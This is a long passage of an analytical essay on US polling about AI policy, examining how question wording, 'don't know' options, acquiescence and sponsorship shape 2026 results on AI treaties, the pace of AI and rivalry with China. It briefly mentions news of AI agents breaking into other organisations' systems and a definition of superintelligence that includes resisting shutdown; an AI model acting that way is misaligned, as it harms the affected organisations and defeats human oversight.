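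Attention to AI treaties and rivalry is much harder to find in the polls. In Pew's open question, anyone who answered "an AI treaty with China" would presumably have been counted under either technology or foreign policy. Together those categories came to 6%, and most of the people in them must have had something else in mind, such as chatbots or Iran. The share whose first thought was AI foreign policy was probably well under 1%. Pew's ratings don't help much either, because the 57% of voters who called foreign policy very important did so during a war with Iran, and we can't tell how many were thinking about AI.

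So AI could keep rising in the rankings without people having formed opinions about a treaty. They may have thought a lot about their electricity bills and their children's job prospects, but hardly at all about inspections or Chinese laboratories. On Zaller and Feldman's theory, worries about bills and jobs would still affect their answers to a treaty question, so a poll could find growing support for an AI treaty because more people disliked data centres.

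### What people know about the race

Knowledge of AI foreign policy is as hard to measure as attention to it, partly because there are few settled facts to ask about. The best available question is from June 2026, when Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI.

| Group | United States | China | Equally advanced | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
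| All adults | 12% | 36% | 18% | 33% |
| Men | 18% | 31% | 22% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 41% | 14% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 43% | 16% | 32% |
| Use AI chatbots | 16% | 36% | 20% | 28% |
| Don't use AI chatbots | 9% | 36% | 16% | 38% |

Only 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced in AI, although American companies had the most capable models in 2026. The ability of the best models is the most common measure, but "more advanced" could also refer to the number of robots in factories or how widely people use AI, so it would be unfair to mark every answer as right or wrong.

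People who used chatbots were less likely to be unsure, but exactly as likely as everyone else to say that China was ahead. Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to put China ahead. There is no obvious reason why Democrats would have different information about Chinese laboratories, so some people may have answered based on how they felt the country was doing under a Republican president.

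These beliefs make it hard to interpret answers to trade-off questions, such as Change Research's question about losing the lead in AI. About a third of Americans think China already has the lead, so for them the question describes a loss that has already happened. They may support regulation because they think there is nothing left to lose, or oppose it because they want to catch up. Others may accept that the United States is ahead because the pollster has said so. Asking people who they think is ahead before asking about the trade-off would help separate these groups, although it would also prompt everyone to think about China.

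Pew's question about AI and global inequality is also relevant to international agreements. About half of Americans (51%) thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% thought it would narrow it, and 25% weren't sure. People with a bachelor's degree were more likely to expect a wider gap (62%) than those without one (46%). These answers are predictions, so they are better evidence of what people expect than of what they know.

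People who know where the parties stand also give steadier answers, as Freeder and colleagues found, but the parties seem to offer little guidance on AI so far. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, 27% on the use of military force and 21% on immigration. Only 17% strongly agreed with either party on AI. Many of the 51% probably had no clear idea what the parties' positions were, though some may have known both and disliked them. The question was about AI policy as a whole, and the parties' positions on an AI treaty are probably even less familiar.

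### What people mean by "AI"

Even well-informed people may be answering different questions if they have different technologies in mind. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?* (October 2025), the newsletter Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", a statement from a national survey by the polling company Ipsos. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about when they answered.

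Most people had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined something abstract or futuristic that they didn't use. But the type of AI mattered less than whether people were thinking about individuals or society. Most considered only how AI affected individuals, for example by saving them time. Just 36% considered any effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or the power of large companies.

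| What people considered | Agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven exaggerated when it called the two groups' answers nearly opposite, because the first group was overwhelmingly positive and the second was only slightly negative. If both groups kept their views, about 87% of people would have to think about society before the overall result became an even split.

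Thinking about society may not have caused the more negative answers. People gave their reasons only after answering, as in some of Zaller and Feldman's interviews, so they may have been justifying their answers. People who already disliked AI may also have been more inclined to think about its effects on society. And the overall result was quite far from that of the original Ipsos poll, which found Americans almost evenly divided, at 42% to 41%. A fairer test would tell a random half of the sample to consider society before answering.

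Still, the study shows that pollsters can't assume people mean the same thing by "AI". Someone who pictures a fitness tracker will probably see no need for a treaty, while someone who pictures a machine that no one can control may want one urgently. These two people could give opposite answers even if they agree about both technologies. Questions about treaties may also lead more people to think about society than questions about products do, because treaties are agreements between countries. If so, someone could praise AI in one poll and support restricting it in another without changing their mind.

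## What does the share answering "don't know" tell us?

In 1978 the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asked people how liberal or conservative they were. 4.7% answered "don't know" when interviewers didn't mention it as an option, compared with 22.4% when they did. The share answering "don't know" therefore depends partly on the format of the question, so the figure from an AI poll means little until we know whether the pollster offered that option.

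### Three formats

A pollster asking about an AI treaty can offer "don't know" or "not sure" as an answer, or offer neither. A stricter method is to ask a filter question first, such as "have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?", and then ask only those who say yes for their opinion.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many experiments on question wording in the 1970s, found that offering "don't know" as an answer typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points, according to Smith. They used the term "floaters" for people who say "don't know" only when pollsters offer it. When pollsters don't, floaters are counted among the supporters and opponents.

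A low "don't know" share can reveal little about how sure people are, as the September 2026 AP-NORC poll shows. About 1% of respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know when asked about President Trump's handling of the economy, and the same was true for immigration (AP-NORC (2026) lists every answer). On the pace of AI, the published answers also leave only about 1% of people unaccounted for. It would be surprising if Americans were as sure about AI as about the economy, so the poll's format probably produces almost no undecided answers on any subject.

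### Opinions on laws nobody knew

The best-known experiments on this asked people about laws that hardly anyone could have had an opinion on. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser (1980) asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

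Some of these people were hiding their ignorance, and a few may have confused the law with a real one they knew. Many others judged it by its name. They supported the Monetary Control Act, which was about bank regulation, because they thought it would fight inflation. Their answers reflected a real opinion about inflation, though they had none about the bill. Someone who has never heard of a proposed "AI safety treaty" could likewise favour it because safety sounds good.

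Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked people different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people gave opinions largely because the way interviewers asked the question and responded to "don't know" made them feel pressure to answer.

Normally, people who didn't finish high school are two to three times as likely as college graduates to give no opinion. But Smith pointed out in *Educated Don't Knows* that this pattern reversed on the invented and obscure laws, because the better educated were more willing to admit that they didn't know. When the question ended with "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?", more people of all kinds declined to take a side, and the gap between the two groups shrank to less than two points on each of the three laws. Pollsters could run the same check on an AI treaty by asking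 about it with and without a "don't know" option. If less educated people are more likely to give an opinion without the option, and the difference disappears with it, then some of them were probably making up their answers.

About two-thirds of respondents declined to take a side on the Public Affairs Act, so these experiments don't prove that the public will answer anything, as people sometimes claim. Those respondents could tell the interviewer they didn't know. In an online poll without that option, they would have to skip the question, which takes more determination. But an AI treaty is easier to understand than the Public Affairs Act, since most people have some idea of what AI and treaties are. The share of answers to AI polls that are non-attitudes could therefore be higher or lower than the third who took a side on the Act.

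### Where did Pew's undecided go?

Two polls from 2026 asked nearly the same question about AI in different formats. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Almost nobody was undecided in the September AP-NORC poll. The last row of the table below shows that poll's exact results, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The three middle rows show what Pew would have found under different assumptions about its undecided respondents.

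| | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Pew, if the unsure had answered like everyone else | 75% | 23% | 2% | – |
| Pew, if the unsure had guessed among the three answers | 68% | 24% | 7% | – |
| Pew, if the unsure had all said "about right" | 63% | 35% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pollsters and journalists often leave out the undecided and recalculate the percentages, which gives the figures in the second row. This assumes that the undecided would have split in the same way as everyone else. AP-NORC should then have found about 75% saying "too quickly", but it found 64%. Assuming that the undecided guess at random gives a much closer result. So does assuming that half guess and half choose "about right", which gives 66%, 30% and 5%. This second assumption is also plausible, because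 people without an opinion tend to choose a middle answer when there is one.

The comparison is imperfect because the polls were seven months apart and used different panels, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States. Opinions may also have changed between the polls. The news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems should, if anything, have led more people to say "too quickly". But Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have persuaded some Republicans that the pace was about right or too slow. Labow reports that 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said "too quickly", compared with 76% of Democrats. To measure the effect of offering "not sure", a pollster would need to offer it to a random half of a single sample.

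In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly even though they could easily have said "not sure", so that majority doesn't depend on people who were forced to pick a side.

A Biden-era poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) asked people whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Half agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Later in the same survey, it asked whether progress should go faster or slower, with no other answers available, and 83% said slower. Even if everyone who had agreed or been unsure chose "slower", that would account for only 67% of the sample. At least 16 points must therefore have come from people who had disagreed, or about half of that group. Some of them probably wanted a slightly slower pace, and others may have been happy with the current pace but had no way to say so. The 83% is therefore a poor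 guide to how many people wanted restraint.

### Is AI harder to answer about than other subjects?

The best comparisons between AI and other subjects come from surveys by the same pollster, because the format matters so much. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) covers a range of subjects, and AIPI's poll includes simple questions about feelings and complicated ones about policy towards China. The table adds Pew's question about the pace of AI.

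| Question | Pollster | Unsure or don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US protect Taiwan with military force? | YouGov | 54% |
| Is the trade relationship between the US and China fair? | YouGov | 47% |
| **Should US companies share AI research with Chinese companies?** | YouGov | 36% |
| **Should Chinese companies lose access to American cloud computing?** | AIPI | 30% |
| Should US companies share medical research with Chinese companies? | YouGov | 30% |
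| Should the US seek a closer relationship with China? | YouGov | 29% |
| **Should exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries be illegal?** | AIPI | 23% |
| **Would it be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress?** | AIPI | 17% |
| **Is AI advancing too quickly?** | Pew | 16% |
| Is the United Kingdom an ally or an enemy? | YouGov | 14% |
| How important is trade with China to the US economy? | YouGov | 13% |
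| Are you afraid of AI? | AIPI | 9% |

None of these questions is about an AI treaty, but they suggest what to expect from a question that is. People find it fairly easy to say how they feel about AI and whether it is moving too fast. They are about twice as likely to be unsure when the question is about AI and China together. A third were also unsure when Pew asked which country was ahead. On AIPI's two questions about China, many people remained undecided even after reading a short case for each side.

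Americans seem to find many questions about China hard, so the difficulty probably doesn't come mainly from AI. Almost as many people were unsure about sharing medical research with Chinese companies as about sharing AI research, and more were unsure whether trade with China was fair. Of the people with an opinion, 84% opposed sharing AI research and 44% opposed sharing medical research. If they had all been guessing, the two figures would have been about the same.

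The Taiwan question had the highest figure, probably in part because of its wording. The question, about whether the United States should help protect Taiwan militarily, ended with "or do you not know enough about the topic to say?" People who feel awkward saying "not sure" may be more comfortable saying they don't know enough, which sounds sensible. In the same survey, only 30% were unsure whether it was more important to take a strong stand over Taiwan or to keep good relations with China. Sending troops is a harder decision, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. Still, if a question about an AI treaty ended the same way, half the public might well say they didn't know enough to answer.

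### Who says "not sure"?

YouGov's survey also shows which Americans were unsure about China. The first column below is for a question about the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

| Group | Opinion of Xi | Closer or more distant relationship with China | China an ally or an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adult citizens | 41% | 29% | 24% |
| Men | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| Women | 49% | 35% | 27% |
| No college degree | 48% | 31% | 28% |
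| College degree | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Democrats | 34% | 27% | 22% |
| Independents | 48% | 33% | 28% |
| Republicans | 37% | 24% | 20% |

Women were more likely than men to say they were unsure, as in Pew's question about who leads in AI. We can't tell from these figures whether women had fewer opinions or were more willing to admit having none. In AIPI's poll, the share who didn't know differed widely by party on some questions. When asked about cutting off Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, 38% of Democrats said they didn't know, compared with 16% of Republicans. Republicans may have found it easier to answer because a tough policy towards China fitted views they already held.

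The gap between people with and without degrees also matters because education seems to affect two kinds of undecided people differently. As the wind energy survey showed, some have no opinion and others are torn. In Converse's Michigan interviews, people could say either that they had no opinion or that they were "not sure, it depends". Smith found that less educated people were 12 points more likely to say they had no opinion, but about three points less likely to say that it depended.

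Most AI polls use "not sure" for both people who haven't thought about the question and people who are torn. College graduates who give that answer about an AI treaty are more likely to be torn than others who give it. Polls could distinguish the two groups by offering separate options, such as "I haven't thought about it" and "I can see both sides".

### Invented answers or an easy way out?

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued that pollsters shouldn't always offer "don't know", even though people without opinions may make up answers when they have to. Answering a question properly takes effort, and many people do only as much as they need to get through a survey, which psychologists call satisficing. Offering "don't know" makes it easy for these people to avoid thinking, even if they have an opinion.

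In nine experiments from three household surveys, Krosnick and colleagues found that people chose the no-opinion option more often late in an interview, when they were presumably tired, and when they answered in secret instead of aloud. People who put in little effort also chose it more often. One would expect these patterns if the option attracts people who can't be bothered to answer. People with less education also chose it more often, but they might have had fewer opinions to begin with.

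Krosnick and colleagues' most important finding was that people's answers were equally consistent from one interview to the next whether or not they were offered a no-opinion option. If the option removed random answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent. In the earlier example where 60% of the public tossed coins, removing all the coin-tossers would raise the correlation between interviews from 0.36 to 1. Because consistency didn't improve, many of the extra answers people gave without the option must have contained some real opinion.

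Those surveys took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans. They asked about eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax, and offered "don't know" to a random half of the sample. If people who choose "don't know" have real opinions like everyone else's, removing the option should increase the number of answers without changing the balance between support and opposition. If they would only be guessing, removing it should push the result towards an even split.

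On most issues, offering "don't know" hardly changed the balance of opinion. Where it did, the difference was usually between one and three percentage points. The effects appeared mainly on issues that people paid little attention to and among people who knew little about politics. So Krosnick may well be right about abortion, where nearly everyone has a view, and wrong about the estate tax. When Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three questions later in the survey with the formats swapped, one person complained that the estate tax question now lacked a "don't know" option and that they still had no idea what to answer.

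People who had a "don't know" option and didn't use it were also more confident in their answers. Elkjær and Wlezien took this as support for their view that the option removes guesses. But the same result would occur if the option removed people with weak but real opinions, since they would be less confident than the rest. The evidence on the balance of opinion is more useful because the two theories predict different results there.

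An AI treaty is probably more like the estate tax than abortion, so a no-opinion option should matter more than usual. But even on such issues, the effects in this experiment were small. AP-NORC's 64% is 11 points below the 75% in Pew's poll when the undecided are excluded, a gap several times larger than usual. The "about right" option may explain some of the gap, since Elkjær and Wlezien's questions had no middle answer for undecided people to choose. Other differences between the two polls may explain the rest.

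### What pollsters lose when they drop the undecided

Pollsters who offer "don't know" must also decide what to do with the people who choose it. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist, argued in *Silent Voices* (2004) that leaving them out can bias the results, because they often lean differently from those who answer.

Berinsky gave two main reasons. On racial integration of schools, some opponents said "don't know" because they didn't want to seem racist, so polls made integration look more popular than it was. On welfare, poorer and less educated people found the questions harder and were more likely to say "don't know". Many of them would have gained from more generous policies, so polls made support for those policies look too low. Berinsky estimated the missing opinions from those of similar people who had answered. The same method had predicted the result of New York's 1989 mayoral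 election, between a black and a white candidate, better than the pre-election polls.

Both reasons could apply to AI, and they would bias polls in opposite directions. If caution about AI is the respectable answer, some people who want faster progress may say "not sure" instead, and polls will overstate support for restraint. People who fear for their jobs may want restraint but find a question about international agreements confusing, and polls will then understate support for it. The first problem is probably smaller in online surveys, where respondents have no interviewer to impress.

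Leaving out the undecided doesn't necessarily skew a poll's result much, even if they belong to different groups from everyone else. In AIPI's question about cloud computing, Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to be unsure. Among people with an opinion, 80% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 90% of Republicans favoured restrictions. If the three groups were the same size, overall support would be 86% whether we left out the undecided or assumed that they shared the views of the rest of their group. The result would be badly wrong only if undecided Democrats disagreed with other Democrats. In Berinsky's cases, the people who hid their opposition to integration did differ from otherwise similar people who answered.

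One simple check is whether the leading answer would still lead if everyone undecided joined the other side. Pew's majority for "too quickly" passes, because 63% is more than half of all respondents. The opposition to sharing AI research with Chinese companies also passes, but only by 53% to 46%. AIPI's question on stopping or significantly slowing AI would end in a tie, at 50% each. However, this check counts only the people who said they were unsure, and more would probably have said so if the polls had used a filter question.

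## How far does question wording move the answers?

In September 2026, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed the idea, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, respondents to the Politico poll were about evenly split over whether to slow AI down if the country might fall behind, although both questions mentioned a downside of prioritizing safety.

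Several other polls that year asked people to weigh safety against something else. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it. AP-NORC had people rate competing with China alongside other goals (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Trump and AI*, a one-page set of results with no named sponsor, reports whether likely voters put safety or innovation first. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) compares Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement with those who don't.

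| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | US adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University, September | US adults | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
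| Politico (news organisation), September | Americans | Is it acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |
| CBS News, September | Americans | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down, but not stop |
| *Trump and AI*, September | 1,007 likely voters | Which do you prioritise most, safety or innovation? | 76% safety, 12% innovation, 11% not sure |
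| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | How important is each of several goals for the government? | "Extremely" or "very" important: about 8 in 10 for human control of AI, slightly under half for competing with China |
| *Poll*, May | Trump voters | Make AI safe "even if that means China develops faster", or beat China "even if it means fewer safeguards"? | Non-MAGA: 54% safety. MAGA: 42% each |
| Change Research, April | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose the lead to China? | Majority for stricter rules |

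### Comparing polls and testing wording

A pollster can measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the same sample. If each half has 1,000 people, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000)). A larger gap is good evidence that the wording changed the answers.

Comparing different pollsters is less reliable, because their polls differ in date, sample and the questions asked earlier, as well as in wording. Dreksler and colleagues warned that results on AI depend heavily on sampling, timing and framing.

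In April 2023, Rethink Priorities made an early attempt to check AI polls for wording effects. YouGov had asked Americans that spring about a pause on certain kinds of AI development, using three different wordings, and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities suspected that such details might pressure people to agree. In its own poll, it said only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour, 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

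Rethink Priorities concluded that support was robust, and that its more neutral wording might explain why support was slightly lower than YouGov found. But one of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition to the pause, and its result (60% to 21%) was similar to those of the other versions. The gap could equally have come from the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and adjusted to match the population.

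Another question in the same survey shows that two pollsters can get quite different results with similar wording. In January 2023, Monmouth University had asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities later asked almost the same question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. That 15-point difference in support is larger than the differences on the pause questions, which were at most 10 points even though the wording was deliberately different. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two pollsters is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect. The gap between Quinnipiac's 86% and Politico's split is more than twice as large, so wording probably explains much of it.

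Rethink Priorities worried about "pseudo-opinions", so it also began a separate project to ask people how they thought about these issues. Similar results from similar questions couldn't show whether the opinions were real, because every version was about a pause that technology leaders had called for, and people with no opinion could have taken the same hint from each.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster proposes

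Some people tend to say yes to any proposal, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In one experiment, Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked a comparable group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

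Some AI questions also make it easy to say yes. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with examples such as developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Of the adults polled, 63% said yes, 17% no and 20% were unsure. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, and the question offered no reason to say no.

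However, acquiescence can't explain Quinnipiac's 86% support. Only 9% were opposed, so 77% of the public would have to be agreeing automatically for the remaining supporters and opponents to be equal in number. Acquiescence could much more easily produce a 55% to 45% result, since that would take only 10% of the public.

### The number of options

Quinnipiac found on its four-option question that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A newspaper could truthfully report either that 77% of Americans wanted to slow or stop AI or that 70% did not choose to stop it.

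If the only options had been stopping and carrying on, the 47% who wanted to slow down would have had to pick one. Support for stopping could then have been anywhere between 30% and 77%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

This may explain a puzzling result from the same month. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence completely. More than two-thirds agreed with it, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, which is over twice the share who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll. But people whose first choice is slowing down may still prefer a pause to no change. The two results are consistent if about four in five of them do.

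Some of the 47% who chose "slow down" in the Quinnipiac poll probably had no opinion and picked it because it sounded moderate beside "stop". The CBS poll also found that people would rather slow AI than stop it, but slowing down would have sounded moderate there too, so that result doesn't show whether the preference is real.

### Naming a cost

Quinnipiac asked three questions about safety rules within a few days, and support fell as the questions demanded more. 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed development, and 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The questions differ in several ways, so the drop from 91% to 86% doesn't measure exactly how many people changed their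 answer because development might slow.

The prospect of slower AI development probably did not put many people off safety standards, since 64% in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was developing too quickly. For them, slower development would be a benefit. To test a real trade-off, a question has to name something respondents would be sorry to lose.

Many people see falling behind China as such a drawback. Change Research had already asked a milder version of the question in March 2025, about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Swartz reported that a majority wanted the rules then, as a majority did in April 2026 when the question named China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with the lead at stake. The 2025 survey also found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's AI development. Swartz concluded that voters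 want both safety and the lead, but mostly choose safety when they can't have both. Acquiescence could account for some of this, since people who say yes to everything would also appear to want both.

Politico's respondents split, while Change Research's didn't. One possible reason is that Change Research asked about stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. People can support rules because they doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead, but that doubt is harder to maintain when the policy is to slow down. Timing may also have contributed. President Trump publicly opposed a slowdown in September, citing China, and Goddard reports that Trump's voters in particular gave priority to staying ahead. The available results don't show how much each factor mattered.

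The May poll avoided a common flaw by stating a downside of each option. It said that China might develop AI faster if safety came first, and that putting speed first meant fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters outside the MAGA movement, 54% chose safety, compared with 42% of MAGA voters. Wording can't have caused that difference, because both groups answered the same question.

In all these questions, the United States tightens its rules or slows down while China does not, whereas a treaty would limit both countries. Someone who opposes the United States slowing down alone might support both countries slowing down together, and someone who doubts that China would comply might reject both options. So neither Politico's split nor Change Research's majority measures support for a treaty.

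### Rating goals or choosing between them

When people rate goals separately, they don't have to give up one for another. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The China figure is close to what Pew Research Center found in June with a similar rating scale, when 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI.

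If 80% rated human control highly and 48% rated competing with China highly, at least 28% rated both highly. These people find trade-off questions hardest, and the ratings don't show which goal they would give up. According to Labow, Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control and innovation but disagreed more about competing with other countries. So a question that makes people choose between safety and competing with China will divide the parties more than a question about safety alone.

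A goal can look much less popular when people have to choose between it and another goal. In *Trump and AI*, only 12% put innovation ahead of safety, although about half of AP-NORC's respondents called innovation highly important. People can value innovation and still put safety first. Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey found a similar gap. An estimated 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

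### Earlier questions

Earlier questions can change answers by reminding people of something, as happened when pollsters asked Americans about Russia before asking whether to admit communist reporters. Fox News warns readers of its polls that question wording and order can influence the results.

In one poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that would limit it. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits.

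The poll asked the same people the question twice rather than randomly assigning them to different versions. Some may have changed their answer because they guessed that the pollster expected them to. A better design would ask everyone only once, and raise the Chinese threat beforehand with a randomly chosen half of the sample.

*Trump and AI* asked about safety and innovation after two questions about President Trump, including one on his handling of AI policy. Majorities of both parties still chose safety (73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats), although the order could have pushed the parties apart if people had treated the question as another verdict on the president. The parties differed far more on Trump's handling of AI, which 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of.

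### "Pause", "superintelligence" and "treaty"

The word "pause" can mean different policies. The 2023 polls were about a pause on certain kinds of AI, Quinnipiac's option was to stop until safety could be evaluated, and the Sanders–Casar proposal would stop advanced development until a regulator had set rules. The second and third pauses could last for months or decades, depending on how hard it is to evaluate safety or set up a regulator. Someone could consistently support the first policy and oppose the third.

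Definitions of superintelligence also vary. In September 2026 the communications firm Bryson Gillette told 1,000 registered voters that it meant AI able to outdo people at almost any task, from science and strategy to persuading others. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Sanders–Casar definition also includes the ability to resist being shut down. A voter who expects humans to stay in control of very capable AI could oppose a ban under the first definition but support one under the second.

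In another pair of polls, a short description may have changed the answers a lot. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A couple of months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine something hostile, but its own poll also offered more answers, and the samples were different.

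Time limits matter too. When YouGov asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without saying by when, 44% said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about the next ten years, and 9% said moderately likely or more. A person who fears extinction in the distant future would be right to answer the two questions differently.

"Treaty" may be the vaguest word in these questions. Even apart from inspections, it could mean a binding agreement with penalties or one that presidents sign and then ignore, and it could limit all advanced AI or only AI in weapons. Most people will probably imagine terms that fit the view they already hold, with supporters picturing a treaty that works and opponents picturing one that China breaks. If a question spelled out the terms, fewer people might support the treaty, but they would be supporting something more definite.

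### Sponsors

Many AI polls come from organisations that want a particular result. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens, paid for a survey that found AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that the campaign called AI a "vote-moving issue". That description was at least premature, because few voters named AI as a priority in other polls that year.

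Sponsors influence polls most through their choice of questions. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute argues for stronger rules on AI, but its polling methods look fairly ordinary. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that it adjusted the sample for age, education, race, past vote and whether people had passed attention checks. But hardly anyone would want a powerful machine without an off switch, and the 86% doesn't show what people would give up to have one.

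A sponsor can also attach a condition that makes a policy easier to support. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Just under two-thirds opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe. People who never want such AI and people who would welcome it once it was safe could both give this answer. Bryson Gillette's 2026 question about companies building superintelligent AI had no such condition, and opposition was lower, at 58%.

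Sponsored polls don't always give more extreme results than other polls. Quinnipiac University also found 86% support for safety standards, and 73% of its respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Results that go against a sponsor's interests are especially credible. America's New Majority Project emphasised the threat from China, but still reported that more people wanted limits on AI than wanted the fastest possible development.

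### When a changed answer is evidence of a non-attitude

A changed answer is evidence that someone lacks a real opinion only if the change in wording should have made no difference. Someone who would accept slower AI, but not a Chinese lead, will say yes to Quinnipiac's question and no to Politico's, and both answers follow from a clear opinion. So a few words can change a poll's result even when people have real opinions, which critics of AI polls sometimes deny.

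| Change to the question | Example | Could someone with a settled opinion reasonably answer differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the proposal | "Slow AI down" becomes "keep AI going at full speed" | No, anyone who supports one should oppose the other |
| Use an equivalent phrase | "Forbid superintelligence" becomes "not allow superintelligence" | No |
| Ask something else first | Questions about China come before one on the pace of AI | No, unless the earlier questions told them something new |
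| Add an option | "Slow down" appears between "stop" and "carry on" | Yes, if they prefer the new option |
| Ask for a choice instead of ratings | "Safety or innovation?" replaces a rating for each | Yes, since they can value both |
| Name a cost | The country might fall behind China | Yes, if they hadn't already allowed for it |
| Define a word | "Pause" becomes "stop until a regulator has set rules" | Yes, if they had imagined something else |

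The classic example of equivalent wordings comes from 1941, when the pollster Donald Rugg asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the country should allow such speeches, 62% said no, but only 46% of a comparable group said it should forbid them. Forbidding something and not allowing it are the same policy, so settled opinions can't explain the difference. Most people may still have had some opinion, because a 16-point gap could appear even if only some of them were improvising.

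The 2026 trade-off questions mostly differed in the costs they named and the options they offered. Those differences could reasonably change an answer, so the questions are poor evidence that people lack opinions about restraint. Pollsters could get better evidence by asking half a sample whether the United States should sign an AI treaty and the other half whether it should refuse to sign one. If 65% said yes to signing and 50% said yes to refusing, at least 15% of the public would have said yes to whichever question they were asked.

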